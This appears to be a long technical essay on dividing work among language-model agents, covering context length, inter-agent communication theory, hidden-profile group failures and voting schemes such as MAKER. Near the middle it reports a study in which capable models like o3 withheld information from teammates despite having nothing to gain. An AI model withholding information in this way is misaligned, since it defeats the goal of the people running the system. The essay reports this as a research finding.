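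Other experiments give less support to short contexts. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances. When Mittal shortened the context by passing on only the current state and the most recent messages, success fell faster as the tasks grew longer. Mittal concluded that the number of steps, not the length of the context, caused the decline. But these tasks had at most 32 steps, each with a brief instruction, so the full context was probably short anyway. Anchan and Sen's model would also predict that frequent handoffs do harm when there is little context to cut.

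*RobotUse* (2026) describes a robot-control system in which a main agent delegates local work to subagents and gets short reports back. Giving all the work to one agent multiplied the average input per call by 4.2 and the cost by 2.4. Success fell from 45.0 to 40.8 per cent, but that is a difference of five episodes out of 120 and could easily be chance. The lower cost is a better reason to split work in this system than the higher success rate.

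### The curve depends on what counts as failure

As a pilot for the ledger experiment, Anchan and Sen tested the same model on padded arithmetic problems at five context lengths. The model often left out the answer line.

| Tokens in context | Wrong number | Answer line missing |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% |

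At the greatest length, 47 of the 51 responses without an answer line still had the correct number, so the best piece size depends on whether the answer line matters. For someone who needs only the right number, the curve appeared flat in the pilot, and one agent should do everything. If the answer line matters too, the curve bends upwards somewhere around 27,000 tokens, which an agent whose context grows by 400 tokens per step reaches at step 67. A handoff before that point has no benefit, so each agent should do as many steps as fit below the bend. Anchan and Sen's estimate of where the curve bends is rough, and they suggest first trying the simpler approach of repeating the instruction next to the question.

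The benefit of splitting can also vary within a single run. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which a model processed a stream of records, recognised duplicates and kept a count. It made more errors in recognising duplicates as the run went on, mainly because the earlier copy was further back. It made no counting errors until the researchers inserted other text, and an exact reminder of the current state before each message eliminated those errors. A split would have helped with recognising duplicates but was unnecessary for counting.

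The pilot and the ledgers tested arithmetic in quite different ways, even though the model was the same. The pilot's padding was unrelated to the problems, whereas a ledger agent had to use what it had read earlier. A curve measured with irrelevant padding will therefore tend to make a single agent look safer than it is on work where later steps depend on earlier ones.

### Five tax decisions and one to five workers

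In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) varied how much work each agent got. The agents had to work out the value added tax (VAT) on 40 international sales. Each sale took five decisions: the type of product, which country's tax applied, the rate, any exemption, and whether the customer had to account for the tax instead of the supplier (a reverse charge). Santos changed only the number of agents, keeping the decisions, tools and checks the same, and an ordinary program coordinated the agents. Each version processed every sale five times.

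| Workers | How they divided the five decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all together | 72.0% |
| 2 | product and country; rate, exemption and reverse charge | 83.0% |
| 3 | product; country; rate, exemption and reverse charge | 83.0% |
| 5 | one each | 77.0% |

The best result fell between the two extremes, as Anchan and Sen's model predicts. But two or three workers did not beat both one and five by the clear margin that Santos had required beforehand. Two workers scored six points higher than five, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 12.5. Santos estimates that settling the question would take about 90 cases.

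The two workers' larger token budget may also explain part of their lead. Santos gave a longer prompt to a single agent without the coordinating program, so that it used nearly as many tokens as the two workers. It got 76.5 per cent right, 6.5 points behind them, and the interval for that gap again included zero.

Where a task is split may matter more than how many workers share it. With one worker, 23 of the 56 wrong answers first went wrong at the choice of country. With two workers, none did. With five, 39 of the 46 wrong answers first went wrong at the reverse charge, which depends on all the earlier decisions but was assigned to a worker that had made none of them. The versions with two and three workers did equally well, and both left the last three decisions with one worker.

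The VAT study's results match the shape the model predicts, but they are weak evidence for the mechanism. Santos did not measure a context degradation curve, and with the values in Anchan and Sen's example, a five-step task would be too short for any split to help. If the advantage of two workers is real, it may come from giving each a narrower job rather than a shorter context.

### Larger pieces for newer models

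A better model may have a flatter curve, which would make the best piece size larger. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for a test of retrieving one of eight similar items from a long text. When the text grew from 256,000–512,000 tokens to 512,000–1 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 91.5 to 73.8 per cent, while that of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fell only from 100 to 96.3 per cent. In nats, Sol's loss rose by 0.215 and Astra's by 0.038, less than a fifth as much. If the slope on a real task fell by the same factor and nothing else changed, the best pieces would be about 2.4 times as long.

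However, retrieving facts is easier than connecting them. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested whether models given a long list of scientific papers and their references could tell if a chain of citations connected two of them. When the chain was 16 papers long, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly answered no and did no better than guessing, although every link was in its context. A flat retrieval curve therefore doesn't show that one agent can handle a long chain of dependent steps. Splitting the list wouldn't help much either, because an agent with only part of it can't follow the chain when a citation leads to a paper in another part.

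Developers have already begun giving each agent larger pieces of work. An engineer at Anthropic described a system for building applications that originally gave each agent one feature, then started a fresh agent with a structured note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed these fresh starts because it tended to wrap up early when it seemed to be running out of context. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not, so the engineer let it work in one continuous session. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into features, and the agent worked coherently for more than two hours to build a music program. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the fresh starts had become "dead weight". These are observations from practice, not controlled comparisons. The continuous sessions also summarised their own earlier text when it grew too long, which brings back some handoff loss.

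That loss seems to be falling too. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43 per cent on a web research test however much room it had for summarising its own context. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 reached 68 per cent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 per cent. Some of that improvement must come from the newer models being better at research. OpenAI's coding tool can let Astra search its earlier contexts, so Astra can still find a test result that it left out of its notes.

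A smaller handoff penalty, *h*, favours smaller pieces, which works against the effect of a flatter curve. The formula contains only the ratio of *h* to λ, so if a new model halves both, the best piece size stays the same and the loss that depends on piece size halves. A model's general quality doesn't show which of the two has fallen more. Measuring them is cheap, at least with a small model. Anchan and Sen's whole ledger experiment took 40,600 calls and 27 minutes, and cost about ten dollars.

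## Deciding what the workers must tell each other

Because the company's refunds can apply to transactions from any earlier point in the ledger, any short note might leave out something a later agent needs. Whoever splits the ledger has to decide what the agents should tell each other, and whether they should share it in advance or only when asked.

### Counting the bits

Communication complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how much two parties have to tell each other to solve a problem. They agree on a procedure, and then each receives a part of the input that the other can't see. They exchange messages until one of them knows the answer. Only the bits in the messages count, however much computation each party does. So if a task needs many bits, cleverer workers can't do it with fewer.

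Suppose the March agent has a table of *K* payments, each marked disputed or undisputed. The September agent has the reference of one payment and needs to know its mark. If only the March agent can send messages, it has to send *K* bits. There are 2ᴷ possible tables but only half as many messages of *K* − 1 bits, so two different tables would have to share a message. Those tables differ in at least one entry, and if the September agent needs that entry, it will give the same answer for both tables and be wrong about one.

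Tolerating some errors hardly helps. Roughgarden (2015) proves in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* that for a random table of at least a few hundred entries, a message a tenth as long as the table leads to a wrong answer at least one time in eight.

If the September agent speaks first, it can identify the payment with log₂ *K* bits, rounded up, and the March agent can reply with one bit. For 1,000 payments, the total is 11 bits instead of 1,000.

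Asking doesn't always save this much. Suppose two agents each keep the books of one subsidiary and want to know whether both subsidiaries paid any of the same invoices. Each agent has a list of the invoice numbers its subsidiary paid, out of *n* possible numbers. This is the disjointness problem, and in the worst case the agents must exchange at least *n* bits to be certain of the answer, however many questions they ask each other.

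The proof needs only the cases in which the second agent paid exactly the invoices that the first did not. There are 2ⁿ of them, and the right answer is always "no". If the agents exchanged fewer than *n* bits, two of these cases would have to produce the same conversation. If the second agents' lists were then swapped between those two cases, each agent would receive and send the same messages as before, so both conversations would still end in "no". But the first agents' lists are different, so after the swap at least one of the two pairs would have an invoice that both agents paid, and "no" would be wrong.

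The number of bits the agents must exchange stays proportional to *n* even if they may make random choices and are sometimes wrong. This is much harder to prove, and Roughgarden considers it the one result to remember from the whole field. But it covers the worst case. If each agent paid only 100 of a million possible invoices, one of them can list its own in 2,000 bits, using 20 bits per invoice. Even 12,000 bits are only 1,500 bytes, which an ordinary program can compare instantly. A language model comparing two such lists by reading them is more likely to make a mistake.

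A small tolerance for error helps far more when two agents want to check that they have the same copy of a file. To be certain, they must exchange as many bits as the file contains. But if they pick the same random set of positions, they can just compare whether the number of ones there is odd or even. If the copies differ, each such check has a 50% chance of showing it, so 20 checks, each with a new random set, miss a difference less than once in a million times, however long the file is.

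For some tasks, the number of turns matters more than the number of words. In pointer chasing, as defined in *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025), two agents each have a list of *n* entries, each pointing to a position in the other agent's list. The agents start at a fixed entry, follow *k* pointers back and forth, and report one bit of the position they reach. If they take turns sending the next position, they need *k* messages of about log₂ *n* bits each. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) proves that extra turns can't reduce the total much further. But *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) shows that with only *k* − 1 turns, the agents need at least on the order of *n*/*k* bits. With a million entries and ten pointers, ten turns take about 200 bits, while nine take something like 100,000.

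Accounts contain such chains of references. A credit note in one agent's files refers to an invoice in another's, which refers to an order in the first agent's files. If a company limits each agent to one question to save money, the agents may have to send each other whole files instead.

### When accurate reports lose the answer

Having each worker send its conclusion instead of its evidence keeps messages short, but it can leave out the information needed to answer the question. Suppose one worker knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type. Asked how likely it is that the delivery matches the order, each worker truthfully answers 50 per cent, whichever type it sees. The person who collects these answers learns nothing from them, although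 the two connector types would have settled the question.

The example comes from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, by Yi-Yun Chu and Xiaobin Shen, who measure the damage as reporting loss. Let *Y* be the right answer, *S* the information that all agents share, *U* their private evidence, and *P* the probabilities they would report if they reasoned perfectly. Then

reporting loss = *H*(*Y* | *S*, *P*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*) = *I*(*Y*; *U* | *S*, *P*)

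where *H* is the uncertainty that remains about *Y*. The expression on the right is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much the private evidence would still reveal about the answer to someone who already had the reports. For the connectors, the reports leave a coin toss and the evidence leaves no doubt, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Better reasoning by the two agents can't reduce it, since both reports are already correct.

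Probability reports lose nothing if the agents' private observations are independent of each other once we know the answer and the shared information. We then only have to avoid counting the shared information more than once. If *O*ᵢ is agent *i*'s odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability) and *O*ₛ is the odds from the shared information alone, the joint odds for *n* agents are

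*O* = (*O*₁ × *O*₂ × … × *O*ₙ) / *O*ₛⁿ⁻¹

In the earlier example, three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time about whether a machine is faulty. Suppose the inspection they share is right 75 per cent of the time, and faulty and sound machines are equally common. The inspection and two sensors indicate a fault, and the third sensor doesn't. The inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1 that the machine is faulty. Each agent combines the inspection with its own sensor, so they report 87.5, 87.5 and 56.25 per cent, which are odds of 7, 7 and 9/7. Multiplying these odds gives 63, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and gives 7, or 87.5 per cent, the same answer someone with all four readings would reach. Without the division, the answer would be 98 per cent. Averaging the reports would give 77 per cent.

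So a manager can safely ask for verdicts or scores when each worker has its own separate evidence about the same thing. It has to ask for the facts when the answer depends on how they fit together. For example, if a supplier has the same address as an employee, the purchasing agent and the payroll agent can each correctly report that they found nothing suspicious, and the manager won't learn that the addresses match.

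### Enough, relevant and understood

Chu and Shen distinguish three requirements for a message. Its format must be able to carry what the answer needs (sufficiency), the sender must pick the relevant evidence (selection), and the recipient must use that evidence correctly (utilisation). They tested these requirements on their invented cases with two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 and a small Gemma model. The table shows results for the larger Qwen model.

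| Task | What the agents sent | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Does a product fit an order? | probabilities, combined by the formula above | 44 of 60 |
| | the specifications themselves | 60 of 60 |
| Look up one of 16 or 64 entries | as many entries as fitted into 64 tokens | 74 of 100 |
| | the query, then the entry | 100 of 100 |
| Look up one of 1,024 entries | the whole table in a compact code | 22 of 25 |
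| | the query, then the entry | 25 of 25 |

In the product task, the connector had to match, and the capacity and temperature rating had to be high enough. All three models got 44 cases right from the probabilities. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their errors came from the format. In another test, Chu and Shen varied how much information the reports left out. Across nine settings, the larger model's actual penalty was within 0.020 nats of the calculated reporting loss. The theory can therefore be used for prediction, at least when someone can write down the probabilities, which nobody could do for a real set of accounts.

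In the lookup with 16 or 64 entries, the message contained the requested entry in only 29 of the 100 cases, so most of the 74 correct answers were guesses. When everyone could see the query from the start, both methods got all 100 right. The advantage of asking also disappeared when Chu and Shen wrote the tables in hexadecimal, with each digit covering four entries. The full table then fitted into 64 tokens, and the model answered all 50 cases they tried. Before building a system for workers to question each other, it's worth checking whether a better format would make the questions unnecessary.

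But a compact message can be hard to read. The model received the complete table of 1,024 entries in about 250 tokens and still misread it three times in 25. When Chu and Shen raised the model's reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it got all 25 right. Asking first avoided the problem with only 28 delivered tokens, but it took three calls to the model instead of one and used about eight times as many tokens in total, including reasoning. Communication complexity does not count reasoning, though a company that runs language models has to pay for it.

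Models can also fail to carry out a good procedure. Gemma was supposed to send the query first, but left it out in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse than with a single message. In the product task, Chu and Shen also let agents speak in turn, which left the first speaker with 21 tokens and advice to send at most two facts, although it had three relevant ones. With the larger Qwen model, the first speaker left out the temperature in 40 of 60 cases. The team got seven cases wrong, and the same model answered all seven correctly when given the complete facts.

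### What extra agents gain in speed

These examples need only two parties, but a company also wants to know how communication grows as it adds agents. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) worked this out in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* for an idealised version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They divide an input of length *N* equally among *w* agents. At each step, an agent writes one token for itself or sends one to others. They measure the time the job takes by the longest chain of steps in which each step must wait for the one before it.

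They studied three kinds of task. In recall, the agents look for the value for a key they all know. In state tracking, the agents follow a state through a series of changes. In *k*-hop reasoning, they follow a chain of *k* facts, such as "the boss of the friend of George". The table leaves out constant factors.

| Task | Messages | Time | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | fixed number | fixed | *w* |
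| State tracking | *w* | *N*/*w* + log *w* | *N* |
| *k*-hop reasoning | *k* | *k* | up to *w* × *k* |

Any number of agents from 1 to *N* can do these tasks, so the minimum depends on how much of the input fits into one context. In recall, only the agent that finds the key has to report. Extra agents make room for a longer input and add almost no communication, but they don't save time, because a single transformer with a large enough context can find the key in one step. Recall needs so little communication here because every agent has the query, unlike the March agent.

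State tracking is the task where splitting saves time. With 1,024 changes and 32 agents, each agent works through 32 changes, and the agents then combine their results in pairs over five rounds. This takes about 37 steps in total instead of 1,024. Each agent must summarise what its changes would do to any starting state, because it doesn't yet know what state the earlier changes will produce.

Twelve agents can each process one month of a ledger at the same time, without knowing the opening balance, if each reports how its month changes that balance. If a month consists of a deposit of 1,000 and then a 1 per cent fee, an opening balance of *x* becomes 0.99*x* + 990. If the next month has only a withdrawal of 500, the two months together turn *x* into 0.99*x* + 490. Each agent has to report only two numbers, the multiplier and the amount added, however many fees there are. The method fails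 if a month includes a refund whose amount is recorded only in an earlier month, because the refund's effect depends on more than the balance.

In *k*-hop reasoning, the facts may be spread so that every step leads to a different agent, which makes the problem a form of pointer chasing with more than two parties. The agents then have to exchange on the order of *k* messages, and adding more agents saves no time in the worst case.

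Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved two general limits. One agent can always imitate a team by playing each member in turn, so a team can't reduce the total work by more than a constant factor. If a task needs only a fixed number of messages, however large the input and the team, a single agent can do it in a fixed number of steps, so saving time by adding agents requires more communication.

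In tests with two Llama models, prescribed procedures based on this theory generally did better than having several agents each do the whole task and vote. The gap widened as the inputs or chains became longer. With chains of only four facts, voting sometimes won, probably because each extra exchange was another chance to fail. The models are now old, and the researchers fixed in advance who would send what to whom, which spared the agents the further difficulty of deciding this themselves.

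### Facts that nobody mentions

Psychologists had already found that difficulty in people. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and each good point went to only one member. These groups still had all the facts between them, but most members entered the discussion preferring B or C. Depending on which facts about B and C they had read, members either leaned towards the same rival or split between the two.

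| What members had read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A afterwards | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Different facts, mostly leaning towards B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Different facts, split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Across both kinds of divided groups, only seven of 38, or 18 per cent, chose the best candidate. Each of the seven included at least two members who preferred A from the start. In the other groups, discussion did little to correct the distorted picture members started with, even though the researchers had told everyone that others might have different information. Psychologists now call this way of dividing facts among members a hidden profile.

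Stasser and Titus explain the result partly by chance. A fact comes up if at least one person who knows it remembers and mentions it. Suppose each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then comes up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. In a group of seven, a fact that everyone knows would come up 92 per cent of the time, and a fact that only one knows would still come up 30 per cent of the time. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, which here favoured B and C.

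Later studies had similar results. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts that everyone knew, but only how much unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A 2012 meta-analysis of 25 years of research by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found the same tendency to discuss common facts and the same failure to find the right answer.

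Language models do it too. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such decisions. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies with people and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. Most tasks have four agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7 per cent of the time, while groups whose members each had part of the facts were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion.

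In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies; that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers; and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam will release water in a minute. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a large fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so people should take the driveway to North Hill. As with the connectors, none of the private facts looks decisive until it is combined with another.

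People did better than GPT-4.1 on the three hand-written tasks. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, still below the 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 went from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent when it had all the facts. Longer discussions didn't close the gap, since the model's accuracy fell again between 15 and 20 rounds. Telling the agents that they had different information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 36.7 per cent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 per cent.

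Larger groups gained less from talking. Discussion added 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one point with seven, as one would expect if facts that every agent already has crowd out the others. But most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks, and each size had different tasks, so the exact decline is uncertain.

Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 tasks to find out whether the agents had failed to share the facts or failed to use them.

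| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two structured rounds, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent first discloses everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When all the facts were available to the agents, both models nearly always found the answer, so the main problem was sharing the facts. In the structured rounds, each agent had to state one or two facts relevant to the decision and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Nobody told the agents that their information differed. Rounds like these would be easy to add to almost any system. Assigning one agent to disagree is less reliable. On the hand-written tasks, it doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

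All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share more readily, but greater general ability doesn't guarantee it. GPT-5 did excellently when it had all the facts, yet in groups it did little better than much smaller models. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a game in which agents lost nothing by helping each other and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information even though they had nothing to gain from it.

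HiddenBench is also harsher than most planned splits, because someone who divides a job usually knows which agent has which files and can tell the agents. But that person still may not know which two facts need to be combined.

### Full state, summary, question or shared records

A planner has four main ways to get information from one worker to another, and can combine them.

The simplest approach is to pass on everything. The sender then can't leave out a fact that turns out to matter, and nobody has to know beforehand which facts belong together. This is clearly the best choice for a HiddenBench task with a dozen facts, but for a ledger it brings back the long context that the company split the work to avoid. The recipient may also misread a complete message, as Qwen did. If every worker sends everything to one manager, only the manager's context has to grow, but the manager then becomes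 the weak point.

A summary is most efficient when the planner can say in advance what the next worker will need, such as the closing balance or the two numbers that describe a month with fees. The risk is that a missing item may go unnoticed. *AgentCollabBench* tests for cases in which an agent in a pipeline drops a constraint and the final output still looks right. Prescribing the fields of a note is therefore safer than asking for a summary of whatever seems important. For the same reason, the fields should hold facts instead of verdicts, unless the workers have independent evidence about the same question.

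Letting workers ask for information works well when what a worker needs depends on something only it knows, such as the reference on a refund. Messages stay short, but every question takes another model call, and a chain of references has to be followed one question at a time. An agent also has to be available to answer, so if the March agent has finished, the company has to keep its context or start a new agent with its files. And a worker asks only about what it suspects is missing, so the members of a group that has just agreed on East Town have no reason to ask about a fire.

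With shared records, workers search a common table or folder instead of asking each other. This is probably the best arrangement for the refunds. Every agent writes its payments into one table with the supplier, date, amount and reference, and the September agent can look up a reference without asking the March agent. Ordinary software can also easily compare whole columns of the table to find invoices that two subsidiaries have both paid. But the agents have to follow the same format, and they must not overwrite each other's work, which happened in Bun's shared folder. In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, Yang, Wang and colleagues gave each agent part of a list and let them sort the whole by broadcasting, messaging each other or using a shared store. Success dropped sharply as the number of agents grew, because they lost track of the shared state, used different conventions and didn't stop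 consistently.

Once the records no longer fit into one context, someone also has to decide which of them an agent sees. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) tested two plausible rules for what a group's memory should keep. Preferring rare facts helped only when those facts supported the right answer, and preferring relevant facts let in misleading ones on the same topic. The model that made the decision also gave extra weight to facts that many agents had stated, which is the same mistake as counting the machine inspection three times. Recording each fact once, with its original source, at least removes the repetition that leads to this mistake.

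## Keeping errors from building up across subtasks

A worker that has every fact it needs can still get its subtask wrong, and the next worker may then build on the mistake. Because the chances multiply along a chain, *n* steps that are each right with probability *p* are all right with probability *p*ⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged this product rule to show how long a chain can get before its chance of success falls to *s*:

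*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A worker that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right has an even chance of completing 693. Once accuracy per step is high, a small gain can make the feasible task ten times as long. An agent would have an even chance of matching all 12,000 payments in the company's ledger correctly only if it averaged no more than about one mistake in 17,300.

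### When the product rule misleads

The rule holds only if nobody repairs mistakes. An agent that gets 1 per cent of payments wrong but later fixes nine in ten of those errors does as well as one that gets 0.1 per cent wrong and fixes none.

An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose an agent gets 1 per cent of payments wrong and each ledger has 100 payments. If the errors fall at random, 37 per cent of ledgers have no errors. If the errors are all in one ledger out of every hundred, because the agent misreads its date format, 99 per cent of ledgers have no errors. If every ledger has one foreign-currency payment, which the agent always gets wrong, every ledger has an error.

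Some errors also cause others. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a wrong ID or a missing filter that later steps reuse as if it were correct, so that the result is consistent but wrong. This increases how much is wrong, but doesn't change the chance that everything is right, since the first mistake had already ruled that out. If the January agent files a supplier under the wrong number, the other eleven agents may mismatch every payment to that supplier. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied runs of 20 to 200 steps and found that the first mistake usually decided the outcome.

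### Models that imitate their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model becomes more likely to make a mistake after it has made some. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even if the total was already wrong.

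Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per turn, that chance would not have fallen to about 50 per cent until turn 69. The researchers found that its accuracy fell as the task went on.

The growing context could explain this, and so could the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the earlier answers themselves, with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely continuations, and a text full of errors is likely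 to continue with more errors.

Larger models still showed self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make later ones more likely, but Qwen3 models that think before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Most leading models now think before they answer, so arithmetic slips should lead to fewer further slips than they did in 2025. However, according to *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), researchers have established self-conditioning only with histories they inserted themselves, in tasks where a mistake changed nothing outside the conversation. Its effect on the newest models in real work is therefore still uncertain. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent looked like self-conditioning, but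 they could not isolate the cause.

Telling models to check their earlier total at every turn did not reliably prevent errors from building up. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked better, which is a reason to start fresh workers, but it worked because the task needed nothing from earlier turns except the total.

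A fresh start can also hide a mistake that still needs fixing. If the March agent booked a payment to the wrong supplier, deleting its messages leaves the wrong entry in the books, and the April agent no longer has any sign of the error. The title of *Cleaning an Agent's History* refers to this danger. A handoff note should therefore leave out failed attempts that had no effect, but list every known uncorrected error.

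### Von Neumann's unreliable machines

Early computers had the same problem, because they contained thousands of parts that could fail. In 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on how to build a dependable machine from such parts. His basic idea, published in 1956 in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, was to run three copies of a machine on the same input and take the majority of their outputs.

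If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. An error rate of 10 per cent falls to 2.8 per cent. But the part that takes the majority is also unreliable. If it gives the opposite of the correct majority with probability ε, the new error rate is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε at 1 per cent, one round of voting cuts the error rate from 10 to 3.7 per cent. With ε at 20 per cent, the error rate rises from 10 to 22 per cent, then to 27 per cent after another round, and eventually to 50 per cent, which is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann showed that the voting part has to fail less than one time in six, because above that every round raises the error rate. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates*, report that Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller later proved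 one in six to be the exact limit for circuits built from three-input parts in which each output goes to only one other part.

Von Neumann's full construction was harder than the simple argument implies. To guarantee that errors stayed under control everywhere in a machine, he needed parts that failed less than 0.73 per cent of the time. The number of parts also roughly tripled with each layer, so ten layers would multiply it by about 59,000. He called this impractical and proposed sending each signal along a large bundle of wires instead, with parts at intervals that pushed the wires back toward the value most of them carried. The wires had to be shuffled before each of these corrections, because wires that branched from the same source would share its errors.

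Von Neumann's vote-counting components could themselves fail, but a company using AI agents can count votes with an ordinary program that makes practically no errors. The counter's error rate, ε, is then close to zero, so voting helps whenever each agent is right more than half the time. If a language model chooses among the answers instead, its own error rate takes the place of ε, and the result can't be more reliable than that model.

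### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to every step of a very long task. Its system, MAKER, plays the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

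MAKER has three parts:

- Each agent makes only one move. It receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns its move and the new position.
- Several agents work on the same move until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. The next agent then starts from that answer.
- The system discards any answer that is in the wrong format or too long, and asks again.

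To find out how often the vote is right, suppose that each answer is right with probability *p* and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is

*p*ʷ⁺ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ʷ

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and its probability is *p*ʷ × (1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one, whatever *w* is. Since all possible sequences pair up in this way, the right answer is also (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one. The chance that it wins is therefore

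*P* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The table shows what this means for a million steps when each answer is right 99 per cent of the time.

| Lead required (*k*) | Average votes per step | Steps decided wrongly | Chance that a million steps are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

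One more vote per step raises the chance of success from 36 to 99 per cent. Each further increase of one in the required lead, *k*, makes errors 99 times rarer, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Less accurate agents need many more votes. Agents that are right 60 per cent of the time need a lead of 40, and about 200 votes per step, to have a 90 per cent chance of completing a million steps.

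MAKER's agents make one move each because votes count together only if they match exactly. Two agents that each make many moves will rarely produce the same series, since a single slip makes them differ. Suppose each move is 99 per cent accurate and the target is a 90 per cent chance of completing a million-step task correctly. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, giving each agent 100 moves would about double the cost, and giving each 1,000 would multiply it by more than 11,000. Without voting, the best subtask size is usually larger, because each handoff then adds a risk that nothing corrects.

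For the full run, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, and required a lead of three votes. All 1,048,575 moves were right. They limited answers to 750 tokens because longer ones were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them and the badly formatted ones reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

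### What made the puzzle easy to vote on

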